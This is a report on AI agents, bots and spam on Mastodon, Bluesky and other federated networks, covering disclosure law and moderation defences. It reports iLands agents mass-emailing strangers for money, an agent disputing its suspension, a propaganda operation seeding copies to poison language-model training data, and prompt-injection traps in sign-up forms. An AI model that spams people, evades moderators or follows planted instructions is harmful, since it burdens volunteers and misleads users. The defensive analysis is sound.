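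A passport check avoids the scan but excludes people without a passport, who are often poor, displaced or stateless. Either kind of check may also frighten away dissidents and whistleblowers, who have to trust that the issuer keeps no record that could identify them. These drawbacks seem too serious to make either check a condition of joining a network. A voluntary credential would do less harm, as long as people without one could still take part normally.

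### Disclosure law and legal responsibility

An AI agent is not a legal person, so somebody else, usually its operator, must be responsible for its posts. How much an operator must have known or intended depends on the offence and the country. Operators may deny responsibility for particular acts, as iLands did when it said it had not directed its agents' emails. Disclosure laws mostly require that an account be identified as automated, not that its operator be named, so they do not settle such disputes.

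#### The EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one. An exception applies when this is already obvious, but the law firm William Fry calls it narrow and notes that the Commission's guidelines include bots on social networks among their examples.

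The guidelines, published on 20 July 2026, also cover AI agents but exclude automation that does not use AI, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The rule therefore applies to an agent that answers strangers on Bluesky but not to a scripted weather bot. People must be told clearly that they are dealing with AI, no later than their first interaction. A bot label on the profile may not be enough, since someone could read the agent's reply in an app that does not display the label. Disclosing it in the first reply would be safer.

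The duty falls on the "provider", broadly whoever develops a system and puts it into use under their own name. A hobbyist who writes an agent and runs it on Mastodon could be its provider, even though a company made the language model. It is less clear who the provider is when someone installs OpenClaw and writes only a persona.

The Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use, but this exemption covers people who use AI systems, not providers. It may also be narrow. heise online's *AI Transparency* reported that, under the Commission's draft of May 2026, privately made content that could influence political opinion would need a label once somebody shared it on a social platform. The law firm Conventus Law noted that the draft did not exempt open-source software. It also said that platforms that only distribute AI content do not count as users under the Act, so a Mastodon administrator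 would not have to label other people's agents.

Article 50(2) separately requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). These marks may not help much with short posts, since a few words leave little room for a hidden pattern and copying the text removes any mark stored alongside it.

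#### California's bot law

California's bot disclosure law took effect in July 2019, before agents of this kind existed. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all or nearly all "not the result of a person", so it is unclear whether it covers an agent whose operator approves some of its posts.

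The law applies only on platforms that had at least 10 million monthly visitors or users in the United States for most of the previous year. No Mastodon server is close to that size. A court might have to decide whether to count each server separately, but the law refers to a website or application, which suggests that servers should be counted separately. An undisclosed agent that sells fake medicine on a small server would probably fall outside this law, although ordinary fraud law would still apply.

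#### The Digital Services Act and small servers

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates services that store or carry other people's content. A host is generally not liable for illegal posts it does not know about, but it must act promptly once it learns of them. If an agent's operator is anonymous, the server's administrator may be the only person a victim or regulator can reach.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), hosts of any size must provide a point of contact, explain their moderation rules, accept reports of illegal content and give reasons when they remove something. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt from many further duties, such as running a formal complaints system. The strictest rules apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA does not require small servers to verify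 who their ordinary users are or to look for undisclosed agents. It is uncertain whether the law covers a server that a volunteer runs for friends without payment, because it is aimed at services normally provided for money.

The organisation behind Mastodon has had to address some of these duties. In *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers*, published in July 2026, Kollmann wrote that it had "multiple exchanges" with Germany's Federal Network Agency about the DSA in the first half of the year. These discussions influenced its new terms and its approach to safety, though Kollmann does not say what the regulator asked for. Mastodon planned another update for December 2026 to explain its rules, how to report illegal content, and how moderation and appeals work. Kollmann contrasts Mastodon's cooperation with the regulator with the European Commission's €120 million fine against X, imposed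 partly for X's misleading verification system.

The new terms cover only mastodon.social and mastodon.online, the two servers the organisation runs. Other administrators have to work out their own obligations. Mastodon has what Kollmann calls "early ideas" for offering them legal advice, and may bring back a tool that generates terms of service.

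## Bulk sign-ups and spam in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, volunteer administrators of Mastodon servers have reported several waves of automated sign-ups, and hosts on the AT Protocol had their own in the autumn of 2026. Administrators often blame AI. Some have good evidence, but others know only that many applications arrived at once, and simple scripts could already submit applications in bulk years earlier.

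### A plausible application to woof.group

Kyle Kingsbury helps run woof.group, a Mastodon server for about 600 queer people who are into leather and kink. Applicants have to write a sentence or two about their connection to that community. Kingsbury writes in *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* (2025) that only a handful of spammers had got past this question in almost six years.

In mid-2025, an applicant with the username mrfr wrote that they valued consent, listed several specific interests and said they hoped to meet people who shared them. Kingsbury thought the text sounded slightly like a language model's, but approved the account because some real applicants write like that too. A few hours later, the account posted an advertisement about graphene batteries with a link to Market Research Future, the company whose name the username abbreviated.

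Accounts called mrfr also appeared on other servers, each with a different personality, such as a car enthusiast or someone interested in green buildings around Washington. The application to loud.computer, which has seven users, included praise for "weird, bold, and expressive online creativity". Moderators at ni.hil.ist rejected an application containing the phrase "a healthy dose of existential reflection".

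Kingsbury strongly suspects that the company or a subcontractor used a language model to assess each server, write a suitable application and produce the posts. A person who had researched the servers well enough to write the applications would have noticed that they were poor places to advertise, because they had active moderators and few readers. One post also summarised a report on the interior design market as if it contained decorating tips. These are good reasons for suspicion, but Kingsbury never saw the program behind the accounts. Kingsbury phoned the company to ask about them but had not heard back when the essay appeared.

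Even if a model wrote all the text, the campaign did not need an AI agent. A script could go through a list of servers, send each one's description to a model and paste the answer into the application form, so the model would write the text without choosing any of the actions. A spammer would probably prefer such a script because it is cheaper and more predictable than an agent.

Administrators who compared notes soon recognised the campaign, because every account had the same name and linked to the same website. Kingsbury expects later spammers to vary these details, mix personal posts with their advertisements and have their accounts reply to one another. Kingsbury also wrote that it would be no surprise if spambots began to contest moderators' decisions by email. Just over a year later, jaz (2026) of the Welsh server toot.wales reported that an AI agent had appealed against its suspension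 and emailed the help line.

### Sign-ups at datasci.social

On 30 August 2026, Szell (2026) announced that the Mastodon server datasci.social would accept only human users. Szell wrote that AI bots had increased attempted sign-ups by more than 1,000% over the previous few weeks, and did not expect the bots to follow the new rule.

An increase of 1,000% means 11 times as many attempts, but Szell did not give the starting number. A server that used to receive two applications a week would now receive 22, which one person could easily read, while one that used to receive 100 would now receive 1,100. Szell also did not explain how the administrators knew that the bots used AI.

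Scripts caused much larger increases before language models were common. In 2023, spammers promoting cryptocurrency investments used more than 1,500 internet addresses to open accounts on mastodon.social, the largest Mastodon server. A programmer working on Mastodon told Krebs on Security (2023) that registrations there went from about three a minute to 900. That is a 300-fold increase, compared with roughly elevenfold at datasci.social.

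The motive can also be trivial. Sunny Garden Hub's *The Sunny Gardener* (2024) traces a wave that lasted almost a week in February 2024 to a quarrel between two groups of Japanese children on Discord. One group apparently used scripts to create accounts with random names on Mastodon and on Misskey, a similar program. Many of the servers they used were small, and their administrators were not watching closely. The size of the increase is therefore not evidence for Szell's claim about the bots at datasci.social, though the claim may well be right.

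### The "Boom Protocol" wave

Less than two weeks after Szell's announcement, administrators on many servers were discussing a wave of bulk registrations that they associated with the word "BoomProtocolProbe". IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, began collecting their advice on 11 September. Its *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026) reported that the attacker had changed approach several times within days and that "Each mitigation is quickly overcome." IFTAS asked administrators to exchange details privately because the attacker might be reading their public posts.

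IFTAS did not give a total for the network, but it reproduced a report from one server, hear-me.social. The administrator had rejected dozens of applications by hand before setting up an automatic filter. On 10 September, the filter blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours. This is very little traffic for a computer, but without the filter a volunteer would have had to review each attempt.

Mastodon's engineers described a wave of sign-up spam "throughout the fediverse", the wider network of servers that exchange posts with Mastodon. In a notice quoted in *購読スパムとかフォローだけスパムとか* (Spiegel, 2026), they warned that a remedy would probably require deep changes to the sign-up process, which might prevent people from registering through existing apps. The attack could therefore make joining harder for genuine users even after it had ended.

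IFTAS lists the wave on its front page under "GenAI Agentic bulk account creation", but the published details do not establish whether language models were involved. The filter at hear-me.social looked for requests from aiohttp, a library that Python programs use to contact websites. This suggests that a program sent the requests directly instead of filling in the form in a browser. Both AI agents and ordinary scripts without a language model can do this.

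The usernames are better evidence of a script. Many apparently consisted of "bp" followed by a hexadecimal string (digits and the letters a to f). A language model told to pass for a person would probably have chosen more convincing names.

The speed of the changes might suggest that an AI agent was noticing when a server rejected its applications, rewriting its code and trying again, but a person could do the same in a few minutes, especially with an AI coding tool. The administrator of hear-me.social assumed that a human was responsible, asking "What is wrong with this person?"

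### iLands and its agents' search for money

Another case in September 2026 definitely involved AI agents, although most of the reported messages were emails. They came from iLands, a platform where people create AI agents with names, personalities and memories. The agents can make things, offer services and look for paid work online.

Each agent has a balance of tokens, the platform's own currency. The balance falls as the agent thinks, writes or does anything else. The founder, Kaixin Tang, wrote on X in August that iLands had more than 27,000 agents, and that about 1,000 tokens paid for $1 of computing. New agents started with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spent about 230 a day on average.

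At that rate, an agent with no income would use up its starting balance in 13 to 43 days. It would then enter a state called Deep Rest, but could recover if it received more tokens. Tang said 173 agents were in this state. An agent that earned $20 and spent it all on tokens could keep going for about 87 days.

#### The emails

Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, received more than a dozen emails from iLands agents in three days. According to Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the agents offered to do research for about $25. The first email came from an agent called Leo Ashford, which wrote to correct a myth about the early web on Smith's error page. Smith, a freelancer, objected to sales pitches from programs offering to do the same work.

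Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that the news site Futurism also received more than a dozen such emails over six weeks. An agent called Yun wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and described looking for work as "a survival mechanic". Its profile picture resembled a child. Yun also wrote that it had not contacted one publication because it had found the publication's policy against AI-written submissions.

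*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, a New York University academic who studies the possible consciousness of AI systems, received about 40 emails in a week, some within half an hour of one another. Sebo said that nearly all of them began by mentioning his research and that most asked for money, as a donation or as payment for work.

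Unlike mrfr, these agents said they were AI agents, often in the subject line. This helped recipients decide whether to read an email, but it did not reduce the number of emails.

#### The founder's reply

Tang apologised to Sebo on X and wrote that iLands had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". That finding came from the company's own review and may be true. But iLands did not need to order its agents to contact strangers, because it had given thousands of them a way to send email and a balance that kept falling until they earned something.

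iLands also publicises agents that succeed this way. It describes on its home page how an agent called Pip wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin to ask for work and got a paid commission. An operator who reads this could reasonably conclude that cold emails are worth trying.

After the complaints, iLands added a link that lets recipients unsubscribe from all its agents' emails, and Koebler confirmed the link was there. Tang said the company was still reviewing rate limits, ways for people to stop further contact, and "cross-agent deduplication", which would prevent many agents from contacting the same person. This last measure is probably the most important for people like Sebo, because even with a limit of one email a day for each agent, 40 agents could still send one person 40 emails a day.

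#### How many agents used social networks

iLands agents have also become active on social networks, mainly X. In August 2026, the company's X account announced that more than 700 agents had X accounts of their own, according to Tangermann. By 23 October, iLands counted 5,210 agents that had posted, interacted with others or updated a profile through a connected account on an outside social network. This was 6.7% of the 77,508 agents that it then listed as active.

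The August and October figures measure slightly different things. The 5,210 includes any agent that has used a connected account at least once, even if the account is not its own. This count covers only X, although iLands also mentions a TikTok account for a band of three agents.

The evidence that iLands agents tried to join Mastodon is much weaker. On 14 September, a moderator of the server wandering.shop, who posts as Managing Barista and Janitor (2026), wrote about sign-up spam on other servers and said the spam had led to Tedium's article on iLands. The moderator did not name any server or account. The agent that appealed at toot.wales had appeared a week earlier, but jaz did not say where it came from.

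A few posts from the same fortnight are not enough to show that iLands caused the sign-ups at datasci.social or the "Boom Protocol" wave. It would not be surprising if some agents had tried to join, because an agent looking for customers has an obvious reason to join a network full of writers and academics, and an agent with an email address can confirm a Mastodon account by itself.

### Hijacked accounts in October

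The next large wave of spam on Mastodon came from existing accounts rather than new ones. In *“share.google” Spam* (2026), IFTAS warned on 17 October that an automated campaign was taking over accounts. Each hijacked account sent messages that mentioned 30 to 40 people and contained a link that appeared to lead to Google. Some people reported that the links delivered malware.

The administrator of infosec.exchange, a server popular with security specialists, suspended hundreds of hijacked accounts in 48 hours. Only two were on infosec.exchange. The administrator thought the attacker was using stolen passwords, probably collected by malware on people's computers. If 200 accounts had each sent one message, 6,000 to 8,000 people could have received a mention.

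Nothing in these reports suggests that a language model was involved. The messages followed a fixed format, and a simple program could log in with a stolen password and send them. Because the campaign used hijacked accounts, it also avoided every check on new applicants. A hijacked account may have years of ordinary posts and real followers, so a moderator who looks at its history will find few reasons to distrust it.

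### An open server as a trap

On the AT Protocol, the Dutch organisation Post-X Society set up its own PDS in the autumn of 2026 and left registration open to find out who would use an unguarded server. According to Post-X Society's *BlueSky botnet buster* (2026), 223 fake accounts registered in two months. New accounts rose from about seven a week at the beginning of September to 53 a week in November.

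The accounts published no posts. Each followed about 36 others on average, for a total of roughly 8,000 follows. Many followed the same accounts. Post-X Society concluded that somebody was using them to make the accounts they followed look more popular than they were.

Some of the accounts they followed impersonated well-known people, including the American political commentator Ron Filipkowski and a senator from Texas. The fake politicians posted provocative political opinions. Another claimed to be an expert in recovering lost cryptocurrency and replied to people who said they had been hacked. A few thousand followers could make such an account more convincing to potential victims. Post-X Society does not know whether the owners of these accounts paid for the followers.

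With 223 accounts, an operator can give each target at most 223 followers. Providing 2,000 would take at least nine servers of this size or accounts from elsewhere. If the operator aimed to provide thousands of followers, the accounts on Post-X Society's server were probably a small part of a larger operation.

There is no sign of a language model here either. The usernames that Post-X Society published, such as claricejqg9351 and danielwmj1396, consist of a first name, three letters and four digits. A script could generate these names and send the follow requests without a language model. The impersonators and scammers may have used AI to write their posts, but Post-X Society did not investigate how they were written.

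Bluesky had banned 167 of the 223 accounts, or 75%, by the time Post-X Society published its results on 27 November. This is a fairly good result for the company's moderators, although they had either not noticed the other 56 accounts or decided not to ban them. The experiment cannot show how common fake accounts are on Bluesky as a whole, because the server was designed to attract them.

### Portal Kombat moves to the AT Protocol

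A week later, on 5 December, IFTAS warned that a pro-Russian propaganda operation was also registering accounts on open AT Protocol servers. IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026) describes the operation, Portal Kombat, as sponsored by the Russian state. IFTAS had tracked its accounts on Mastodon and other ActivityPub servers for more than a year, and says the operation redirected its account creation to the AT Protocol in November.

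According to IFTAS, the accounts are meant to spread thousands of copies of the same post so that language models are exposed to large amounts of pro-Russian material. Decentralisation helps because each Mastodon server that receives a post can show a copy at its own web address. A company that collects web text to train a model may therefore collect the same claim from many sites. A chatbot that searches the web could also treat the copies as separate sources.

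The spam in this case targets language models, but it may have been produced without them. IFTAS has published examples and templates of the operation's usernames and profile biographies, and invites hosts to compare them with their own accounts. Reusable templates are typical of a script, though an operator could have used a model to write them.

Portal Kombat registers only a handful of accounts a day on each server, which keeps it below the limits used to detect a sudden flood. Even five a day would add up to about 1,800 a year on a single server. The accounts on Post-X Society's server also arrived slowly, at fewer than eight a day even in November. The similar pace does not mean that the same people were responsible, since Post-X Society's accounts followed others without posting, while Portal Kombat's purpose is to publish.

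Spammers have used neglected servers before. IFTAS's *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024) describes an attack that came partly through six unmonitored servers. Administrators stopped almost all of that spam within 48 hours, because it was obvious and they could block the servers it came from. A slow campaign gives administrators less reason to look, and people may not notice posts meant for programs that collect text.

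IFTAS says the activity on the AT Protocol is still developing. In its public advisory, it does not say how many accounts there are or explain how it attributed them to Portal Kombat, although it keeps some identifying details private so that the operation cannot adapt. In its tracking list, it calls the accounts "suspected". IFTAS does not report in the advisory that the activity has changed any model's answers.

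### Which harms need an AI agent

A simple script could have caused most of the harm in these episodes. Adding a language model to write text makes some of the harm worse, but only a small part depends on a model that chooses its own actions.

| Harm | Simplest program that could cause it | What more AI would add |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time for moderators | A simple script | Applications that take longer to judge, and appeals |
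| Genuine applicants turned away | A simple script that fills the queue | Suspicion of applications that real people wrote |
| False popularity | A simple script | Posts that make the followers look real |
| Propaganda aimed at language models | A simple script that copies posts | Different wording in every copy |
| Personal requests for money | A script that uses a model to write | A choice of whom to contact, and replies to their answers |

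#### Moderators' time

A moderator who recognises a username pattern, such as "bp" followed by random characters, can reject the application in about five seconds. At that speed, rejecting the 59 sign-up attempts at hear-me.social would have taken about five minutes.

An application like mrfr's takes longer to review. Kingsbury was somewhat suspicious when he read it and still made the wrong decision. If the moderator spent two minutes on each application like this, checking the applicant's address and asking other administrators whether they had seen something similar, 59 applications would take about two hours.

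An AI agent can also take up moderators' time after they reject it, as jaz found. A script could send a standard appeal to every server, but it could not easily read the reason for a suspension and dispute it.

#### Genuine applicants

Spiegel points out that spam fills the approval queue and makes genuine applications hard to find, a problem any script can cause. Some administrators then close registration altogether, which keeps real people from joining.

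Language models add the risk that a moderator will mistake a person for a program. Kingsbury wrote in a reply to a reader that several friends had recently found that aggressively rejecting suspected AI text got real people banned.

Suppose a server normally receives 10 genuine applications a week, and bots submit another 100, raising the total elevenfold. A moderator who rejects 90% of the bots and mistakenly rejects 10% of the people would admit 10 bots and nine people. More than half of the new members would be bots, and the server would turn away one person a week. An isolated person rejected by a server like woof.group may have no good alternative.

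#### False popularity

A follow is a single request with no text, so operators do not need a language model to send one. Models become useful if operators want the followers to look real on inspection. An account with no posts that follows 36 strangers is conspicuous, which may be why Bluesky banned so many of those on Post-X Society's server. A model could easily give each account a biography and a few posts about football or gardening, making the fake followers harder for moderators to recognise.

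#### Propaganda aimed at language models

A script can easily post thousands of copies of the same text. Identical copies are also the easiest to remove, and companies that train language models commonly delete duplicates from their data, so thousands of copies might have little more effect than a few. A propagandist could make this filtering less effective by using a language model to reword or translate each copy. The operation does not appear to do this yet, since IFTAS describes copies of the same post.

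#### Personal requests

For decades, spammers have sent form letters asking for money. A language model lets them mention something specific to each recipient, such as Sebo's research or the myth on Smith's website. A script could do this by giving a model a list of people and their web pages.

The emails from iLands differed from ordinary spam because, by Tang's account, nobody had planned them. A spammer can delete duplicate addresses from a mailing list before sending, but the iLands agents each chose whom to email, and many apparently decided that an expert on AI consciousness was a good person to ask.

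The same thing could happen on an open social network, where every agent can find the same popular post. If 1% of the 5,210 iLands agents that have been active on social media answered it, its author would receive 52 replies, even though each agent had posted only once.

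## Sign-up checks, rate limits and fees

Administrators can screen people before opening their accounts, limit how much each account can do, or charge for accounts and posts. All three make automated abuse harder or more expensive, but they also hinder people who have done nothing wrong.

### Checks before an account opens

#### CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA stops scripts that can only fill in a form, but it does not stop a person from solving the puzzle and then handing the account to an agent.

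Limited evidence suggests that CAPTCHAs also stop some agents. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security expert Schneier published an email from a sender who claimed to be an AI agent with $4.75 and a day to turn it into $10. According to the email, CAPTCHAs kept the agent out of four Mastodon servers and most servers running Lemmy, a Reddit-like program that also uses ActivityPub. The agent's computer was too small to run a full web browser, so a better-equipped agent might have got further. Schneier thought the email read like AI writing but accepted that a person might have been behind it.

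The sender also complained that websites treat agents that declare themselves the same as agents that hide what they are. This is true of CAPTCHAs, which block a hobbyist's labelled weather agent as readily as a spammer's program.

Mastodon warns administrators that a CAPTCHA can make registration much less accessible to blind people and those with low vision. It also lists a privacy concern, because servers have to rely on a central company. Mastodon supports only one provider, hCaptcha.

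#### Email addresses

Administrators can refuse sign-ups from email domains that provide temporary mailboxes. Eugen Rochko recommended this during an earlier spam attack, according to TechRadar's *Mastodon is being hit with an increasing number of spam attacks*. IFTAS's *Suspected Portal Kombat Accounts* suggests also comparing MX records, which name the server that receives a domain's mail, to see whether several unfamiliar domains use the same one.

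Email checks miss fraudulent accounts at large, respectable providers. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) describes a growing market in such accounts. A server cannot block a major provider's domain without turning away a large share of its genuine applicants.

An unusual email address is also poor evidence against an applicant. *A Minute from the Moderators*, by the team that runs the Mastodon server Hachyderm, points out that many people use a different address for every service as a security measure.

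#### Invite codes

An invite code shows that someone with access to the server was willing to admit the newcomer. The standard PDS software requires one by default, according to self.surf's *Native Invite Codes*, so a host with open registration has usually turned the requirement off. longform.social's *Using PDS Gatekeeper to keep your account secure* reports that botnets look for such hosts and create accounts there in bulk.

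A sign-up code screens newcomers only as well as its issuer does. The PDS host self.surf shows developers how an app can generate a code for each newcomer and use it immediately, without the person seeing it. This stops programs that contact the host directly, but the app then needs its own checks.

On Mastodon, members can often create invite links. IFTAS reported that Portal Kombat's accounts were creating unlimited invite links for the operation's other bots. Administrators who rely on invitations should therefore restrict who can issue them and how many people can use each link.

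Invitations work well for a group of friends, but they are hardest on people who know nobody on the server, including those who want to join because they are isolated.

#### Manual approval

Hachyderm's moderators say that most bots used to be easy to spot, but more applicants now seem to use automation to write plausible reasons for joining. They suspect AI in many cases and say they can confirm it in some, but they note that simple scripts can do the same.

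Hachyderm's moderators look for evidence outside the application. If an applicant mentions an account on another server, the moderators send it a private message to check that the same person controls it. If an applicant names a member who will vouch for them, the moderators ask that member. This evidence is much harder to fake than a paragraph of text, but someone new to the network may have no other account and know no member who could vouch for them.

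Moderators cannot message an applicant through Mastodon while the application is pending, and they cannot reverse a rejection. Hachyderm therefore sometimes approves a suspicious account and immediately freezes or suspends it, because the applicant can appeal against a suspension. This may confuse the applicant, but it lets the moderators correct a mistake.

This work takes time, and most moderation teams are unpaid. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, summarises an IFTAS survey of more than 400 servers, which together host about a third of known fediverse accounts. Among servers with more than 10 accounts, 58% have moderation teams made up entirely of volunteers. Over the previous year, 27% of respondents had felt close to burnout and another 14% had experienced it. Kyle Kingsbury of woof.group, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote of lacking "the time or emotional energy" to screen out regular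 attacks by language models when every wrong decision could mean someone loses their community.

GoToSocial, another ActivityPub server program, added settings for a daily registration limit and a backlog limit in *v0.18.0 rc2*. These limit moderators' workload, but if spam uses up the day's allowance, genuine applicants have to wait. Hof reports that 60% of respondents want to delegate defence against bots and spam to shared services, which would spread the work without turning people away.

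#### Questions that expose automated applicants

A few servers have application forms with an instruction that a person would ignore and a language model might follow. Schneier published a second email, also from a self-described AI agent, with a survey of these traps. The sender had contacted 497 Lemmy servers, of which 477 responded and 257 required an application. Eight of the 257 forms (3.1%) contained a trap.

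The sign-up form on lemmy.ml, the largest server in the survey, includes an instruction for bots to ignore the rest of the form and give the answer to a sum. Another form contains an instruction in invisible characters. Both use prompt injection as a defence, and an application that follows either instruction is strong evidence that a language model read the form.

The eight servers with traps are larger than average and host about 13% of the users in the survey. Only three of them ask for something a program could check automatically. On the other five, a moderator still has to read the answer.

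Hidden-instruction traps miss scripts that paste the same text everywhere without reading the form. They will also catch fewer agents as models get better at ignoring instructions from strangers. More troublingly, they could catch people who use a chatbot to translate the form or improve their English, because the chatbot might follow the hidden instruction. These applicants would never know why the server rejected them. Moderators should therefore ask an applicant who triggers a trap a question before refusing them.

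### Bluesky's rate limits

A rate limit counts actions and ignores what they contain. Bluesky's *Rate Limits* gives each account on the company's own servers 5,000 points an hour and 35,000 a day. Creating a record, such as a post, like or follow, costs three points. Updating one costs two, and deleting one costs one. An account that only posts can therefore publish:

5,000 ÷ 3 = 1,666 posts an hour

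35,000 ÷ 3 = 11,666 posts a day

At the hourly maximum, the account would use up its daily allowance in seven hours. Spread evenly, 11,666 posts a day is one every 7.4 seconds. Void, one of the busiest agents on the network, could have published its first 30,000 posts in less than three days without exceeding the limit.

Bluesky intended its rate limits to be high enough not to affect any human users, even the most active. The limits stop programs that try to follow every account or like every post, but they do not prevent an agent from annoying hundreds of people a day.

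The company has other limits for logins, sign-ups and requests:

| Action | Limit | Who shares the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | 30 in five minutes and 300 a day | Everyone using the account |
| Creating accounts | 100 in five minutes | Everyone using the internet address |
| All API requests | 3,000 in five minutes | Everyone using the internet address |

Bluesky's limit on creating accounts is high enough that someone could in principle create 28,800 a day from one internet address, although they would have to pass the sign-up challenge for each one. A much lower limit might block students at a university or customers of a mobile network, who often share an address.

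Such limits are weakest against attacks from many addresses. If the spammers who flooded mastodon.social in 2023 had spread their 900 registrations a minute evenly over 1,500 addresses, each address would have created only three accounts in five minutes, far below a limit of 100. The programmer who described the attack to Krebs on Security said that nothing in Mastodon's software could detect it, and briefly closed registration on the organisation's two servers.

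Mastodon allows 300 API requests every five minutes, or one a second on average, according to Czuryszkiewicz (2026). Reading a timeline also uses requests, so this limit is not directly comparable with Bluesky's limit on posts.

### Limits on a self-run server

Bluesky's limit of 11,666 posts a day applies to accounts on Bluesky's servers. On a PDS run by someone else, the administrator sets the limit. The standard PDS software turns limits on by default, but any administrator can remove them, including a spammer who runs their own PDS.

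The next check is at the relay. AT Protocol's *Going to production* warns administrators that the relay may limit their whole server if they remove the limits on individual accounts. Bluesky says its relay limits new hosts to 50 events a second, 1,500 an hour and 10,000 a day. Posts, likes and follows count as events.

Every account on the host shares this allowance, so a new PDS with 100 accounts gets an average of 100 events a day per account. The whole server can do less in a day than one account hosted by Bluesky. This strongly restricts a spammer who sets up a new host, but an honest community could also reach the limit. On a new server with 1,000 members, 10 actions a day from each would be enough.

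Administrators of growing servers can ask Bluesky to raise their limits. When self-hosting first opened, they also needed permission to connect, and AT Protocol's *Early Access Federation for Self-Hosters* told them to join a Discord group and request that their server be added to the relay. New hosts no longer need this permission, but Bluesky still decides how much of their activity its relay will carry. Other companies can set different limits on their own relays, and posts above Bluesky's limit stay on the host, where other services can collect them.

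Mastodon has no equivalent relay. Each server's administrator controls its limits, and administrators of other servers can only decide what to accept from it. On Nostr, each relay's operator sets its limits. Farcaster is stricter because the network's rules cap messages at 200 a day for each unit of storage, so operators can't avoid the cap by running their own server.

### The cost of a spam post

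A registration fee makes somebody pay before they can post. Its effect on a spammer depends on how many posts each account publishes before a moderator removes it. Suppose an account costs *c*, posts *r* times a day and survives for *T* days. It publishes *r* × *T* posts, so each post costs:

*c* ÷ (*r* × *T*)

With a price of $0.50, about what an agent pays to join Farcaster by following Neynar's guide, 100 posts a day and 10 days before removal:

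$0.50 ÷ (100 × 10) = $0.0005

A dollar therefore buys 2,000 posts. The network can raise the cost by charging more, lowering the cap on posts or removing the account sooner:

| Change | Price of account | Posts a day | Days before removal | Cost of each post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.50 | 100 | 10 | $0.0005 |
| Fee 10 times higher | $5.00 | 100 | 10 | $0.005 |
| Cap 10 times lower | $0.50 | 10 | 10 | $0.005 |
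| Removal 10 times faster | $0.50 | 100 | 1 | $0.005 |
| All three | $5.00 | 10 | 1 | $0.50 |

Each change multiplies the cost by 10, and all three together multiply it by 1,000. This stops a profit-seeking spammer only if a post costs more than it earns on average. If one post in 100,000 leads to a $100 sale, the average post earns $0.001, so the spammer makes a profit when a post costs $0.0005 but loses money when it costs $0.005.

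The three changes affect this spammer equally, but their effects on other users differ widely. Every newcomer would have to pay the $5 fee, and Farcaster has already found that far smaller charges put people off. A cap of 10 posts a day would be a nuisance in any lively conversation and would make most conversational agents useless. Faster removal doesn't affect ordinary users unless moderators remove the wrong accounts, but it requires more moderators or better detection.

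If accounts are free, the formula gives a cost of zero no matter how low the cap is or how quickly moderators act. Caps and moderation still reduce spam from each account, but the spammer can replace the account for nothing. In practice, *c* should also include the time and equipment needed to pass the sign-up checks. A CAPTCHA that takes a person 30 seconds works like a small fee on each account, because an honest applicant solves it once while a spammer has to solve one for every account.

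#### Payment for each request

A charge for each post adds the same amount to the cost of every post, however long the account survives. Neynar charges a tenth of a cent for each submission, which would raise the cost in the example from $0.0005 to $0.0015 a post, enough to make the spammer lose money. At the same price, Void's first 30,000 posts would have cost $30.

The charge is for Neynar's service, so it does not apply to posts that reach Farcaster by another route. Bluesky's API is free, according to Rhumb's *Bluesky Api* (2026).

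One reader of Schneier proposed letting visitors choose between solving a CAPTCHA, paying $0.00001 and doing a small amount of computation. This would give honest agents a way in that they currently lack. But the suggested price is far too low to deter spam, since a dollar would buy 100,000 posts. A price high enough to deter it would burden operators of free, useful agents that answer a lot of questions, and people who have no convenient way to make tiny payments.

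#### Proof of work on Nostr

Nostr has no central seller of accounts, but a relay can require proof of work, which makes the sender's computer do a lengthy calculation before it posts. Every post has an ID, a long number computed from the post's contents. The sender's software adds a counter to the post and tries different values until the ID starts with enough zeros in binary. The relay can check the result with a single calculation.

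Each additional zero doubles the average number of attempts. Twenty zeros take about a million attempts, and 27 take about 134 million. Suppose a rented processor makes a million attempts a second and costs $0.02 an hour:

| Zeros required | Average time | Computing cost of each post |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 second | $0.000006 |
| 27 | 134 seconds | $0.0007 |

Requiring 20 leading zero bits of proof of work adds almost nothing to a spammer's costs. At 27 bits, the work for each post costs slightly more than the $0.0005 in the Farcaster example, but a phone making 100,000 attempts a second would need about 22 minutes to do it. A graphics card making a billion attempts a second would need about a seventh of a second.

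The main weakness of proof of work as a defence is that it burdens people with old phones more than operators with powerful hardware. Phone users can have another computer do the calculation, because it does not require their private key, but they then depend on whoever provides that service. A modest requirement can still stop very crude floods, and it needs no payment system and reveals nothing about the sender.

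### Reputation scores on Farcaster

Reputation scores rate accounts on what they do after sign-up. Neynar gives Farcaster accounts a quality score between 0 and 1, based on their activity and how other accounts interact with them. An app can use the score to decide whose replies to show. The score does not indicate whether an account belongs to a person, so a useful AI agent can earn a good one.

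New spam accounts often behave in ways that a score could detect. Warpcast, then Farcaster's main app, examined an account that the investigator ZachXBT had identified as a source of spam. The account had posted and reacted many times soon after it opened. An account that starts this way and gets few replies from established users could reasonably be given a low score.

Scores work less well against accounts that behave well at first. A hijacked or purchased account can have years of good history, and fake accounts can interact with one another to look popular. A good score should therefore count for less when an account suddenly changes its behaviour.

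Honest newcomers have no history, so if apps hide accounts with low scores, they may struggle to get the replies needed for a higher one. This problem is more serious because Neynar both calculates the score and runs the main app. Other developers can ignore the score or publish their own.

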